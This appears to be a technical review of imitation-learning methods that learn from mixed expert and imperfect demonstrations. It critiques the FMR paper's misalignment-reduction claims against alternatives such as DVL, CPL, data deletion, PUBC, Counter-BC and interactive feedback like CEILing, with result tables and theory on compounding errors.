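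The least successful case was DemoDICE on SlowWalk with 10 expert demonstrations. FMR barely reduced its misalignment, and its return fell from 0.39 to 0.33. Poole and Lee suspect the large action space is the cause and suggest tuning DemoDICE better.

All these comparisons measure FMR against a weak baseline, because cloning 10 expert demonstrations alone works better than cloning the mixture on both navigation tasks.

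### The headline percentages

The abstract of the FMR paper reports "up to a 98% reduction in misalignment", and the text gives a figure for each task. Recomputing these from the most precise results available gives:

| Task | Reported reduction | Recomputed reduction |
|---|---|---|
| PathM | Up to 92% | 89% (from 12.3% to 1.4%) |
| PathBB | Up to 67% | 69% (from 15.3% to 4.8%) |
| SlowSwim | Up to 98% | About 95% for ReCOIL (from 1.8% to 0.09%) |
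| SlowHop | 75% | 42% to 75%, depending on the method and the data |
| SlowWalk | Up to 76% | 77% (from 24.3% to 5.5%) |

Most of the discrepancies are probably due to rounding. For example, 12.3% and 1.4% become 0.12 and 0.01 at two decimal places, which gives the reported 92%. The SlowHop figure is more misleading. Poole and Lee describe a 75% reduction "across all ratios and algorithms". DemoDICE reached 75% with 25 expert demonstrations, but IQ-Learn's reductions ranged from 51% to 59% and ReCOIL's from 42% to 66%.

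The 98% reduction in misalignment comes from SlowSwim, where some methods had little misalignment to remove. It may refer to DemoDICE with 50 expert demonstrations, whose misalignment fell from 4% to a value that rounds to zero. It could also refer to ReCOIL, but in either case misalignment fell by no more than about four percentage points. BC on PathM had a smaller relative reduction of 76%, but its misalignment fell by 32 points, so a larger relative reduction can accompany a smaller practical improvement.

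### Reading the standard deviations

The standard deviations in these results are large because each episode either succeeds or fails. The standard deviation of such outcomes follows directly from the success rate p, as √(p(1 − p)). BC with FMR, for instance, has a success rate of 0.88 ± 0.32 on PathM, and the formula gives 0.32 for p = 0.88. The standard deviation measures the spread of single episodes and adds no information about how precisely the average is known.

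The 2,500 episodes are not independent, because they come from only five training runs. If they were, the standard error of the average would be less than one percentage point. Five runs that each succeed 88% of the time would produce 0.88 ± 0.32, and so would four perfect runs and one that succeeds 40% of the time. The standard deviation cannot distinguish these cases, and the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on the method.

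For misalignment, the standard deviation is more informative, because an episode can score anywhere from 0 to 1. BC alone on SlowHop has a misalignment of 0.51 ± 0.45. The largest possible standard deviation for that average is 0.50, which occurs only if the robot is above the speed limit for the whole of some episodes and below it for the whole of the others. Since 0.45 is close to that maximum, the robot seems to hop fast throughout some episodes and slowly throughout others. FMR has a misalignment of 0.20 ± 0.34, and its standard deviation is still fairly close to the maximum for its average, 0.40. The penalty therefore probably reduced the number of fast episodes more than it slowed the robot within each episode.

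With so few runs, small differences are weak evidence. Chance is much less likely to explain improvements of 20 or 30 points, especially when all four base methods improved.

### The same labels as rewards

Poole and Lee also gave the labels to two other algorithms, because beating a method that has no labels does not show that FMR is a good way to use them. Both algorithms also received a positive label on every expert action, since their performance could drop sharply without those positive labels.

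Dual-V Learning (DVL), also from Sikchi and colleagues, is a reinforcement-learning method related to ReCOIL that learns from fixed recordings. It estimates each recorded action's value as its reward plus the discounted value of the next state, then clones the recordings, giving higher-value actions more weight. Poole and Lee replaced the reward with the feedback label. A label can then influence earlier actions, which FMR's penalty does not allow. However, the cloning weights are always positive, so a bad label can make DVL imitate an action less but cannot push the policy away from it.

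The other algorithm, Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), learns from comparisons between short segments of behaviour. Each cell in the tables below gives success or return, followed by misalignment. The columns give the numbers of expert and imperfect demonstrations.

PathM:

| Method | 50 and 50 | 25 and 50 | 10 and 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCOIL, no labels | 95.1%, 11.3% | 91.6%, 12.3% | 85.5%, 15.0% |
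| DVL | 77.3%, 14.8% | 65.5%, 23.0% | 52.0%, 30.8% |
| CPL | 87.2%, 9.8% | 79.6%, 16.0% | 56.5%, 30.2% |
| ReCOIL with FMR | 98.8%, 1.5% | 97.4%, 1.4% | 94.7%, 2.0% |

SlowWalk:

| Method | 50 and 50 | 25 and 50 | 10 and 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCOIL, no labels | 0.95, 16.6% | 0.91, 24.3% | 0.75, 34.4% |
| DVL | 1.01, 11.1% | 1.01, 15.4% | 0.94, 30.5% |
| CPL | 0.74, 20.0% | 0.72, 32.6% | 0.56, 41.4% |
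| ReCOIL with FMR | 0.95, 4.0% | 0.93, 5.5% | 0.69, 16.5% |

DVL did worse than unlabelled ReCOIL on PathM but better on SlowWalk. Poole and Lee conclude that DVL "cannot properly utilize feedback", which fits the PathM result better than the SlowWalk one. The difference may arise because only PathM has a goal to reach. If every good step earns a reward of 1 and the episode ends at the goal, reaching the goal stops the rewards. With DVL's discount factor of 0.99, a good route with 100 steps left is worth about 63, while one with 10 steps left is worth less than 10. An action that turns back towards a well-labelled part of the arena can therefore have a higher value than one that finishes the task. On SlowWalk, a reward for every good step encourages the robot to keep walking, as intended.

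With 10 expert demonstrations on SlowWalk, DVL earned 94% of the expert's return but exceeded the speed limit on 30.5% of its steps. ReCOIL with FMR earned only 69% of the expert's return but exceeded the limit less often, on 16.5% of its steps.

### The same labels as preferences

CPL comes from Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, who start from the idea that people judge behaviour by regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best available choices. Two clips that both fail to reach a goal may earn the same reward, but a person will prefer the one that moves towards it. In the form of reinforcement learning that CPL assumes, an action's advantage under the best policy equals a constant, called the temperature, times the logarithm of that policy's probability for the action. CPL can therefore score a segment directly from the policy:

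S = temperature × Σ log π(a|s),

where the sum runs over the steps of the segment. (The original also discounts later steps, but Poole and Lee set the discount factor to 1.) If S₊ is the score of the preferred segment and S₋ that of the other, the loss is

−log[exp(S₊) / (exp(S₊) + exp(S₋))].

Training raises the probability of the actions in the preferred segment relative to those in the other segment, without a separate learned reward or value function.

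Poole and Lee cut the demonstrations into segments of 64 steps, added up the labels in each, and treated the segment with the higher total as preferred. The total doesn't show which steps were mistakes. Suppose one segment contains 10 steps labelled −1 and another contains 20, with no other labels. The first is preferred, so CPL encourages all 64 of its actions, including the 10 bad ones, and discourages all 64 in the second, although 44 of them had no bad label. FMR would penalise only the 30 labelled actions. Over many comparisons, bad actions appear more often in rejected segments, so CPL can still learn to avoid them, but the signal is less direct.

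CPL judges whole segments, which does little harm when nearly everything in the bad segments is bad. That may be why it did well on SlowHop, where most of the imperfect demonstrations exceed the limit. Its misalignment there was 2.2%, 2.4% and 7.1% as the expert data shrank, against 2.9%, 4.7% and 6.6% for ReCOIL with FMR, and both kept nearly all of the expert's return. Poole and Lee's statement that ReCOIL with FMR consistently achieved the best trade-off therefore doesn't hold for SlowHop. On SlowSwim, both methods matched the expert's return, with misalignment below 0.5%. CPL fell well behind on PathM, where many imperfect segments mix useful and harmful steps.

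Poole and Lee attribute CPL's poor results on SlowWalk to the number of possible actions. This number may matter because CPL's loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the compared actions. Hejna and colleagues give an example with three actions, in which people compare only the first two and prefer each equally often. A policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 then has the same loss as one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, although the second usually takes an action that nobody compared. Hejna and colleagues counter this by giving the rejected segment's score less weight, and Poole and Lee did the same. Even so, with 729 actions in every state, a policy has many more actions outside the data to which it could assign probability.

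The way the labels were made may also have contributed to CPL's poor result on SlowWalk. CPL also did poorly in one of the tests by Hejna and colleagues with a simulated walking robot, where it scored 48 and two methods that learn a reward first scored 72 and 77. They suspected that the person who gave the preferences had followed preset rules instead of judging regret. The speed-limit labels on SlowWalk also come from a rule. But the SlowHop labels do too, and CPL worked well there, so the rule alone doesn't explain the poor result.

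### How much of the lead comes from ReCOIL?

The comparison with DVL and CPL changes more than the use of the labels. FMR had the strongest base method, ReCOIL, whose imitation loss draws on the distinction between expert and imperfect data. DVL and CPL replace that loss with their own. Putting FMR on BC instead gives a different ranking. These are the results with 25 expert and 50 imperfect demonstrations:

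| Task | BC with FMR | DVL | CPL | ReCOIL, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathM | 88%, 10% | 66%, 23% | 80%, 16% | 92%, 12% |
| PathBB | 65%, 20% | 65%, 18% | 69%, 20% | 72%, 15% |
| SlowSwim | 0.95, 3% | 1.00, 2% | 1.00, 0.2% | 0.99, 0.4% |
| SlowHop | 1.05, 20% | 1.08, 12% | 0.99, 2% | 1.07, 14% |
| SlowWalk | 0.79, 21% | 1.01, 15% | 0.72, 33% | 0.91, 24% |

BC with FMR clearly beat both alternatives only on PathM. On SlowWalk it did better than CPL but worse than DVL, and on SlowHop it had the highest misalignment of the four. ReCOIL, without labels, roughly matched or beat BC with FMR on every task. An engineer who currently clones all the data together might get a similar improvement by switching to ReCOIL, without having to label anything.

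Adding FMR to ReCOIL still reduced misalignment on all five tasks. It is unknown whether another way of using the labels would have helped ReCOIL as much. ContraDICE, which Hoang and colleagues designed for good and bad demonstrations, would be a closer competitor than DVL or CPL. It could treat the steps with negative labels as its bad data, but Poole and Lee did not include it.

Tuning also differed between the methods. Poole and Lee chose FMR's settings on PathBB with 10 expert demonstrations, using the same measures they report for that task, and adjusted them again for SlowWalk. DVL mostly inherited ReCOIL's settings. For CPL, they searched 120 combinations of segment length, number of segments, temperature and weight on the rejected segment, and chose among them by performance on PathM, PathBB and SlowWalk, so lack of effort does not explain CPL's weaker results. CPL came closest to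 FMR on SlowSwim and SlowHop, the two tasks not used to choose CPL's settings.

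## Is it better than discarding the bad demonstrations?

Anyone who can label a recorded mistake can also delete it and clone what remains. Deletion is a stronger baseline for FMR than cloning all the data, because it already removes the harm the mistakes do. In Poole and Lee's experiments, deletion would not have required labels, since they knew from the start which demonstrations came from the expert. The imperfect data are worth keeping and labelling only if they contain something useful that the expert data lack.

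### Deleting a mistake or penalising it

Take the junction where the recordings contain five bad turns and one good one. With FMR's default settings, the probability of the bad turn compares with deletion as follows:

| Bad turns labelled | FMR | Deleting the labelled turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0 |

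If every mistake has a label, deletion works much better, because FMR still clones the mistakes it penalises. If some labels are missing, FMR works slightly better. Its penalty lowers the probability of the bad turn itself, which also counteracts the unlabelled copies that deletion leaves in the data.

Deletion has a larger advantage when every recorded action in a state is bad and there are many actions to choose from. With cloning as the base method, FMR still gives a single labelled mistake a probability of 0.43, regardless of how many other actions exist. Doubling the penalty, as Poole and Lee did for the walking robot, lowers this to 0.22. If we delete the mistake and the policy picks at random among the robot's 729 actions, the probability is about 0.001. However, a random action may be no better than the mistake, and a real network would carry over some behaviour from similar states.

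Discarding a bad demonstration reduces coverage because it also removes the good steps, which may be the only examples of how to act in some states.

### Ten expert demonstrations on their own

Poole and Lee tested the simplest form of deletion in an appendix. They trained BC and IQ-Learn on 10 randomly chosen expert demonstrations and compared them with ReCOIL plus FMR, which had 10 expert and 50 imperfect demonstrations. Each cell gives success or return, followed by misalignment:

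| Task | BC, expert data only | IQ-Learn, expert data only | ReCOIL with FMR, all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathM | 71.0%, 16.7% | 80.1%, 8.8% | 94.7%, 2.0% |
| PathBB | 85.4%, 6.8% | 88.3%, 7.6% | 70.8%, 9.7% |
| SlowSwim | 1.00, 0.04% | 1.00, 0.03% | 1.00, 0.09% |
| SlowHop | 0.97, 1.4% | 0.97, 1.6% | 0.99, 6.6% |
| SlowWalk | 0.94, 7.1% | 0.77, 13.6% | 0.69, 16.5% |

FMR was clearly better only on PathM. On SlowSwim, all three methods were close to perfect. On PathBB, cloning the expert data reached the goal about 15 percentage points more often than FMR, although the three-point difference in misalignment could be chance. On SlowWalk, cloning the expert data had a much higher return than FMR and less than half the misalignment.

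The returns on SlowHop were similar, but FMR's misalignment was almost five times that of the policy cloned from expert data. The cloned policy's misalignment had a standard deviation of only 0.6 percentage points across episodes, so it broke the speed limit slightly in nearly every episode, much as the expert did. FMR's standard deviation was 16.8 points, which suggests that its higher misalignment came from a few episodes in which the robot hopped fast for long stretches, as in the imperfect data, and that it kept to the limit in most others.

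The FMR paper's appendix shows that leaving out the noisy demonstrations works better when they are uninformative, as on PathBB. The abstract says the method remains robust "even when learning from scarce aligned and uninformative noisy demonstrations", which holds in comparison with other methods that train on the same mixture. Poole and Lee are more careful in their discussion, where they conclude that imperfect demonstrations must have some relevance to the intended behaviour for FMR to be effective.

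Extra expert data did not reverse the result. On PathBB, ReCOIL with FMR needed 25 expert demonstrations, along with the 50 labelled ones, to roughly match BC trained on 10 expert demonstrations alone. On SlowHop, it still had a misalignment of 2.9% with 50 expert demonstrations, twice that of BC with 10. Poole and Lee did not report results for expert-only training with 25 or 50 demonstrations, which would probably have been even better.

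The test also changes the base method along with the data, and ReCOIL is a stronger method than BC. Some of the main results allow a fairer comparison, in which the base method stays the same and both policies have 10 expert demonstrations:

| Task and base method | Misalignment, expert data only | Misalignment, all data with FMR |
|---|---|---|
| PathBB, BC | 7% | 33% |
| SlowSwim, BC | 0.04% | 3% |
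| SlowHop, IQ-Learn | 1.6% | 32% |

In all three cases, discarding the imperfect data worked far better than keeping and labelling them. Even on SlowSwim, where most of the imperfect data resemble the wanted behaviour, BC with FMR did not match BC on clean data.

Most of PathM's gain in success came from the imperfect data and the stronger base method, while nearly all of its gain in alignment came from the labels. With the imperfect data and no labels, ReCOIL reached the goal in 85.5% of episodes, compared with 71.0% for BC on expert data, but its misalignment was hardly better, at 15.0%. Adding FMR raised success by another nine points and cut misalignment to 2.0%.

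### Stacking blocks with few good examples

The best evidence for keeping bad data comes from Abdolmaleki and colleagues, who tested PMPO on a simulated robot arm that stacks red, green and blue objects. The policy takes camera images and readings from the arm's sensors as input. The data are 140,000 episodes from an earlier reinforcement-learning experiment, which had run until the agent stopped improving.

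Abdolmaleki and colleagues used the task's rewards to train a value function on all 140,000 episodes, then used it instead of human judges to label the first 40,000. They counted actions with a positive advantage as accepted and those with a negative advantage as rejected. The other 100,000 episodes had no labels and entered the policy's training only through the cloning term, which keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

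| Terms in the loss | Data used | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | All 140,000 episodes | 24 |
| Accepted actions | Accepted part of the first 40,000 | 27 |
| Cloning and accepted actions | All, with extra weight on accepted actions | 26 |
| Cloning and rejected actions | All, with a penalty on rejected actions | 77 |
| All three | All, with both kinds of label | 93 |

Cloning everything did badly because many of the episodes were bad. Cloning only the accepted actions did little better because the first 40,000 episodes contained few of them. Adding the rejection term to cloning tripled the reward, and using all three terms nearly quadrupled it.

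Abdolmaleki and colleagues say they constructed the data set to make the effect strong, and that it may be weaker in more natural settings. The way they split the data put filtering at a particular disadvantage. They could have used the value function to label the remaining 100,000 episodes too, which would have given the accepted-only policy many more examples to clone.

The experiment also didn't test the closest equivalent of deletion, which is to remove only the rejected actions and clone everything else, including the unlabelled episodes. In theory, this could achieve much of the same gain. If all the data is labelled and the weight is the one PMPO's derivation prescribes, the best policy for the combined cloning and rejection terms is exactly the one that results from deleting the rejected actions. The jump from 27 to 77 therefore shows that the unlabelled episodes were worth keeping,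 but not that pushing away from bad actions works better than deleting them. The penalty may still have had an extra benefit here because only some of the data had labels, and a penalty on labelled mistakes can also suppress similar mistakes in the unlabelled episodes, as at the junction.

### When imperfect data are worth keeping

Most of the difference between these results comes from overlap, which determines how much useful behaviour the imperfect data contain, and the scarcity of clean data, which determines how much the policy needs that behaviour.

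On PathM, many of the imperfect runs pass through the intended corridor, and 10 expert demonstrations were not enough to learn the route reliably. The corridor may be hard to learn from few examples because the agent cannot detect the hazards on either side. On PathBB, by contrast, the agent can follow walls that its lidar detects.

Neither condition was enough on its own in Poole and Lee's tests. On SlowSwim, the overlap was high, but 10 expert demonstrations produced a nearly perfect policy, which left little to gain. On PathBB, the policy had room to improve, but few of the imperfect runs showed the right route.

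The ContraDICE experiments by Hoang and colleagues are a more extreme case of scarcity. Cloning only the single good trajectory scored 2.9 on average, against 26.4 for cloning the unlabelled set, so discarding the mixed data was the worse choice here. This result would not carry over to a mixture with no expert behaviour, since the unlabelled sets deliberately included expert trajectories.

Whether to discard demonstrations also depends on how they are imperfect. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) measured how many demonstrations from weaker operators match those from stronger ones, using robomimic, a collection of robot demonstrations by people of varying skill. On a simulated manipulation task called Square, a data set from the weaker operators had to be 1.55 times as large to produce the same success rate within a 25-second limit, but only 1.11 times as large with a 100-second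 limit. The weaker operators were mostly slow, and policies trained on their data still finished the task, but late. Discarding such demonstrations could waste a lot of useful data. By contrast, none of Poole and Lee's imperfect navigation runs enters the goal.

### The missing comparison

FMR's labels apply to individual time steps, so instead of discarding whole demonstrations, an engineer could keep only the well-rated segments of the imperfect data and clone them together with the expert data. Poole and Lee did not test this, although they had the labels for it.

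*How to Better Train VLAs* (2026) draws lessons from a robot-learning competition. (A VLA is a vision-language-action model, which controls a robot from camera images and written instructions.) Several teams filtered or reweighted whole episodes, and one of them removed episodes that were unusually short or long. But an episode with a mistake may also show how to recover from it. A policy trained on the whole episode learns the mistake along with the recovery, but removing the episode loses the recovery, which is especially harmful when the data set is small. The paper therefore recommends judging segments instead of whole episodes, so that engineers can remove the harmful parts and keep the recoveries.

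A fair test would train the same base method in three ways: on the expert demonstrations alone, on the expert demonstrations plus the well-rated segments, and on all the data with FMR. On PathM, adding the segments should help, because the imperfect runs contain many good stretches. If the policy trained with them matched FMR, the labels would help only by identifying good behaviour, and the penalty would be unnecessary. If FMR did better, the penalty would be contributing something that selecting good segments cannot. On PathBB, there would be few segments to add, so the policy trained with them should do about as well as the one trained on expert demonstrations alone, and better than FMR.

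The driving experiment by Beck and colleagues comes closest to this test. Their signed loss did better than cloning only the positively scored actions. This is some evidence that penalising mistakes can work better than discarding them, but the experiment was small. Their loss also differs from FMR's because a negative score replaces the cloning term for that action instead of competing with it.

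### Filtering without step-by-step labels

Labelling every step takes time, so FMR should also be compared with methods that sort the data automatically. *Improving Behavioural Cloning with Positive Unlabeled Learning* (Wang, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) presents one such method, PUBC. It starts from a small set of expert trajectories, typically 0.1% to 0.4% of the size of the mixed data, and trains a classifier to recognise the same expert elsewhere in the data.

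The classifier needs negative examples, but nobody has labelled any. PUBC creates them by pairing states with actions that do not belong to them, such as an expert's state with a random action. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Several classifiers learn to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the mismatched ones.
2. Each classifier scores a whole trajectory by averaging its scores for the individual steps.
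3. Trajectories that most of the classifiers accept become the new set of positive examples.
4. The process repeats until fewer than 2% of the trajectories change sides, and BC then clones the accepted set.

On mixed data from simulated walkers and from a three-fingered robot that pushes and lifts a cube, PUBC sorted 99.6% of trajectories correctly. The policy scores below are averages over 12 data sets, on a scale where 1 is the maximum:

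| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Cloning all the data | 0.46 |
| Cloning the half with the highest rewards | 0.62 |
| DWBC, which weights each example by how expert-like it appears | 0.73 |
| PUBC | 0.81 |

Here, discarding the doubtful trajectories worked better than giving them less weight, although PUBC's classifier was also better than the classifiers it was compared with. Filtering by reward worked well only in some cases. Wang and colleagues say it requires a large performance gap between the expert and the others, a known share of expert data and little noise in the rewards. PUBC still used rewards on the three-fingered robot, where Wang and colleagues took the highest-scoring 0.4% of episodes as the initial expert set.

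Some data sets in the PUBC experiments mixed two experts of similar skill but different habits. On one of these, with a simulated humanoid, a policy cloned from both experts scored 0.69, while one cloned only from the trajectories that PUBC selected scored 0.85. Competent demonstrations can therefore harm a policy if they conflict with each other.

PUBC suits data sets in which some complete trajectories are good. It would probably reject all of Poole and Lee's imperfect navigation runs, because each ends by circling the goal, and clone only the expert data. That would be the better choice on PathBB but the worse one on PathM, where runs that fail overall still contain useful behaviour.

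Other automatic filters try to score quality directly, but some scores work poorly. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) found that scores based only on the actions, such as how smooth a movement is, fail to detect the structural defects that make policies worse. A demonstration can also look unusual without doing any harm. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* reports that intuitive measures of quality sometimes led to worse policies than choosing demonstrations at random. Its own method, Cupid, trains a policy on all the data, runs it, and uses the results to estimate how much each demonstration contributed to success or failure. This bases the score on task performance, which is what the engineer cares about, but the robot has to run a flawed policy first.

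*Quality over Quantity* avoids those trial runs by using influence functions, which estimate how much each training example lowers the policy's error on a small set of trusted demonstrations. Its filter removed failed demonstrations and significantly improved the resulting policies. As with PUBC, a person has to supply a few good examples but does not have to review the rest.

### Repairing actions instead of removing them

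*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* instead assumes that a recorded action is close to what the demonstrator meant. Its method, Counter-BC, creates a set of alternative actions within a fixed radius of each recorded action. The policy can then satisfy the loss with any action in the set.

Suppose a driver passes through four almost identical states and steers 10, 14, 9 and 13 degrees to the left. A flexible network trained by BC may reproduce all four angles. With a radius of 3 degrees, any angle between 11 and 12 degrees falls within all four sets, so Counter-BC can learn one consistent action instead.

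For each recorded action the loss is

−Σ π̂(a′|s) log π(a′|s),

where the sum runs over the alternatives a′ in the set, and π̂ is the policy's own probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1 within the set. The loss is lowest when the policy puts nearly all its probability on one action inside the set. A radius of zero gives ordinary BC. If the radius is too large, the policy can become too simple for the task, and in some tests it did worse than BC.

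Counter-BC improved on BC by 10% on a simulated road intersection, 39% on balancing a pole, 21% on moving a can with a robot arm, and 2,370% on car racing. The car racing figure is probably so large because the cloned policy drove only a short distance, and a small baseline inflates a percentage. In a physical test with data from 20 people, a robot arm playing air hockey also hit the puck more often with Counter-BC than with the three other methods tested. The improvement depends on the demonstrations being noisy, since all the methods performed about equally when the simulated demonstrators made no errors.

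The method needs no labels, but it can correct only small errors. At the junction, a turn of 30 degrees towards the hazard and one of 30 degrees towards the corridor are too far apart for a small radius to span. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* acknowledges that when demonstrators do clearly different things, the policy will probably settle on one of them. With five bad turns and one good one, it would most likely settle on the bad turn.

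The same difficulty is worse in SlowHop. Its fast hops don't wobble or fail, so a method without labels or trusted examples has no basis for rejecting them.

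## Can feedback on recorded actions fix mistakes in new situations?

A label on a recorded action can change the policy's behaviour in an unrecorded state only if the network treats the two states alike. People can avoid this limit by giving feedback while the policy acts, because their labels then cover the states it reaches. How much the limit matters depends on how much of the task the recordings cover and how closely the policy can copy good behaviour.

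Suppose an agent trained on the PathBB data drifts away from the wall into a part of the arena that no demonstration visited. FMR's penalty has no term for that state, so the agent's behaviour there depends on what the network learned elsewhere. Poole and Lee's formal coverage assumption does not rule out mistakes there, because it only requires the policy to give some probability, in every state, to each action that the intended policy would take. A softmax policy always does so, even where it is almost certain to act badly. Poole and Lee suggest that future work could extend labels to similar state-action pairs, but this would help only close to the recordings.

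Because the penalty doesn't account for an action's consequences, it also treats a harmless mistake the same as one that leads the agent into an unfamiliar situation, if both have the same label.

### How one mistake leads to others

Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake on 0.1% of its steps in states that the expert visits, and an episode lasts 100 steps. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the policy would average 0.1 mistakes per episode. But if the first mistake takes the agent to an unfamiliar state and it never recovers, every later step is wrong too, and the average rises to 4.9. In a 200-step episode, the average is 18.8, almost four times as many, because there are more chances to make the first mistake and more steps after it.

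If a policy's error rate in the expert's states is ε and an episode lasts H steps, the number of wrong steps can grow in proportion to H²ε. Spencer and colleagues contrast this with DAgger, an older interactive method in which the policy acts and an expert supplies the right action for each state it reaches. A policy trained with DAgger performs worse than the expert by at most uHε, where u is the largest drop in performance that one mistake can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. When mistakes are easy to undo, u is small and the gap grows only in proportion to H.

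### Why longer episodes may not make cloning worse

The classical argument holds ε fixed as episodes get longer. However, a longer demonstration also gives the learner more examples. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the usual cloning loss, −log π(a|s), can exploit them. Let R be the largest possible total reward, n the number of demonstrations and |Π| the number of policies the learner can choose from, so that log |Π| measures how complex the choice is. For an expert that always takes the same action in a given state, the cloned policy's shortfall is at most, up to constants and a confidence term:

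- in the classical analysis, R H log |Π| / n;
- in the new analysis, R log |Π| / n.

If each step can earn a reward of 1, R equals H, so the shortfall grows with H instead of H². In the example above, doubling the episode length would roughly halve the error rate per step. The average number of wrong steps would then rise from 4.9 to 9.7, the same share of the episode.

The proof uses the probability that the policy departs from the expert at least once during an episode. Until the first departure, both visit the same states, so this probability is the same whether the policy or the expert chooses the actions. Recordings of the expert are therefore enough to estimate it, and a departure lowers the total reward by at most R.

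The result holds only if the policy can represent the expert's behaviour and uses the same parameters at every step. Under these conditions, no interactive method can improve on the bound for every task. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed may still grow with H². In experiments by Foster and colleagues, the cloned policy's shortfall did not increase with episode length for a simulated walker or an Atari game. It did increase in a task that required closing a sequence of brackets correctly, and they attribute this to longer sequences requiring a more complex policy.

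This weakens one argument for collecting feedback while the policy acts, but it does not make labels unnecessary. The guarantee is about matching the demonstrator, including the demonstrator's mistakes. A feedback penalty is designed to move the policy away from the recorded behaviour, so the guarantee no longer covers the resulting policy.

### Value feedback has to cover the right states

In Proposition 4.2, Foster and colleagues also give an example where feedback on the value of actions helps a learner greatly, but only if the learner receives it while acting. The task has two steps. Half the actions at the start lead to an easy state, where every action earns a reward of 1. The other half lead to a hard state, where only half the actions earn the reward. The expert picks at random among the actions that lead to the easy state, so no demonstration enters the hard state.

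Value feedback measures how much worse each action in a visited state is than the expert's choice, assuming the expert takes over afterwards. On the demonstrations, this feedback is zero for every action. Even a first action that leads to the hard state gets zero, because the expert would act correctly there. The learner has not learned what to do in that state and cannot learn it from feedback on the recorded states.

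A learner that acts for itself can choose its first action at random. After seven episodes, it has a more than 99% chance of having visited the hard state. One visit is enough, because the feedback identifies every good action there. The learner can then earn the full reward from either state without learning which first actions the expert prefers.

By contrast, Foster and colleagues show that learning from the demonstrations takes a number of episodes proportional to the number of actions, even with value feedback on every recorded state. The same holds for a learner that acts for itself but sees only the expert's actions. Both results apply to learners that must produce a policy of the same form as the expert's, which chooses at random among half of the actions. Without that restriction, a learner could copy a single recorded first action and reach the easy state every time. Foster and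 colleagues expect that a more complicated example would remove the restriction, but they do not give one.

A good-or-bad label contains less information than this feedback because it covers one action instead of all of them. The label would still work here if a person gave it while the learner acted. A learner choosing at random would find a good action in the hard state in one episode out of four, and could then repeat it.

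The proposition also assumes that all the recordings come from the expert, which isn't true of FMR. Imperfect demonstrators may enter the hard state. Labels on their actions there could supply the missing information without interaction, as long as at least one action is good. Beck and colleagues recorded deliberate swerves for a similar reason.

### When recorded states are enough

Spencer and colleagues divide imitation tasks into three regimes, according to whether the policy can represent the expert and whether the demonstrations cover the states it will reach:

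| Regime | Can the policy represent the expert? | Do the demonstrations cover the states it reaches? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Enough expert data |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, though perhaps rarely | Expert data and a simulator |
| Hard | No | No | An expert who responds during training |

A drone flying through a forest illustrates the regimes. In the Easy regime, cloning can reduce the error rate towards zero, so errors have little chance to build up. In the other two regimes, some error always remains, perhaps because the policy is too simple or cannot observe everything the expert can.

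In the Goldilocks regime, the policy visits any state at most C times as often as the demonstrator does. The loss from cloning is then at most HCuε or H²ε, whichever is smaller. With 100 steps (H), an error rate (ε) of 0.1%, u = 1 and C = 10, this bound is 1, compared with 10 in the worst case and 0.1 for DAgger. Spencer and colleagues propose a family of methods, ALICE, that removes the factor C from the bound. ALICE uses a simulator to find which states the policy reaches, then corrects for the difference between these and the recorded states. For instance, it could give ten times the weight to a state that the policy visits ten times as often as the demonstrator does.

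Offline labels could be enough in the Easy regime, where the main danger is copying mistakes, and sometimes in the Goldilocks regime. There, though, the important states may be so rare in the recordings that their labels barely affect the loss. Weighting the penalty as ALICE weights demonstrations would address this without more human labels, but it would require a simulator. In the Hard regime, the policy reaches states that have no recorded actions to label.

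Imperfect demonstrations can move a task out of the Hard regime by adding states that the expert avoids. But the regimes assume that the recordings show what the expert would do in those states, and they don't if every action recorded in a state is labelled a mistake.

Poole and Lee's experiments provide little evidence about the Hard regime. Cloning just 10 expert demonstrations produced nearly perfect behaviour on SlowSwim and SlowHop, which suggests that both tasks are Easy, like the standard benchmarks that Spencer and colleagues examined.

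### Feedback while a robot acts

In *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2021) had people supervise a robot arm while it learned. Their method, CEILing, combines evaluative and corrective feedback. The robot first trains for two minutes on 10 demonstrations. It then begins to act, using a camera image and its joint positions to choose an action 20 times a second. Training continues in the background on everything recorded so far.

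The teacher watches and has two ways to respond. If the robot goes wrong in a way that is easy to fix, the teacher adjusts its movement with a remote controller, and the software records the corrected action. If the mistake is hard to fix, the teacher presses a button to mark the behaviour as bad until further notice. For each step the loss is

−weight × log π(a|s).

The weight is 1 for steps that the teacher leaves alone and 0 for steps marked as bad. For corrected steps, it is the number of uncorrected steps divided by the number of corrected ones. If the teacher corrects one step in five, each corrected step gets a weight of 4, so the two groups count equally overall.

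CEILing gives bad actions a weight of 0, so it ignores them instead of penalising them. Its evaluative labels therefore filter the training data, much as deleting bad segments from a recording would. Its advantage over FMR is that the labels and corrections apply to states the robot reached by itself.

Ten volunteers with five minutes of practice trained simulated arms on four tasks. Chisari and colleagues repeated each experiment three times, with a different volunteer each time. The table shows success rates in 100 test episodes without any help:

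| Method | Close microwave | Push button | Lift lid | Unplug charger | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, 10 demonstrations | 78% | 25% | 28% | 20% | 38% |
| Evaluative feedback only | 81% | 41% | 42% | 32% | 49% |
| Corrections only (HG-DAgger) | 71% | 75% | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Cloning, 100 demonstrations | 88% | 80% | 56% | 74% | 75% |
| Corrections and all uncorrected steps (IWR) | 89% | 91% | 85% | 83% | 87% |
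| CEILing | 92% | 94% | 96% | 95% | 94% |

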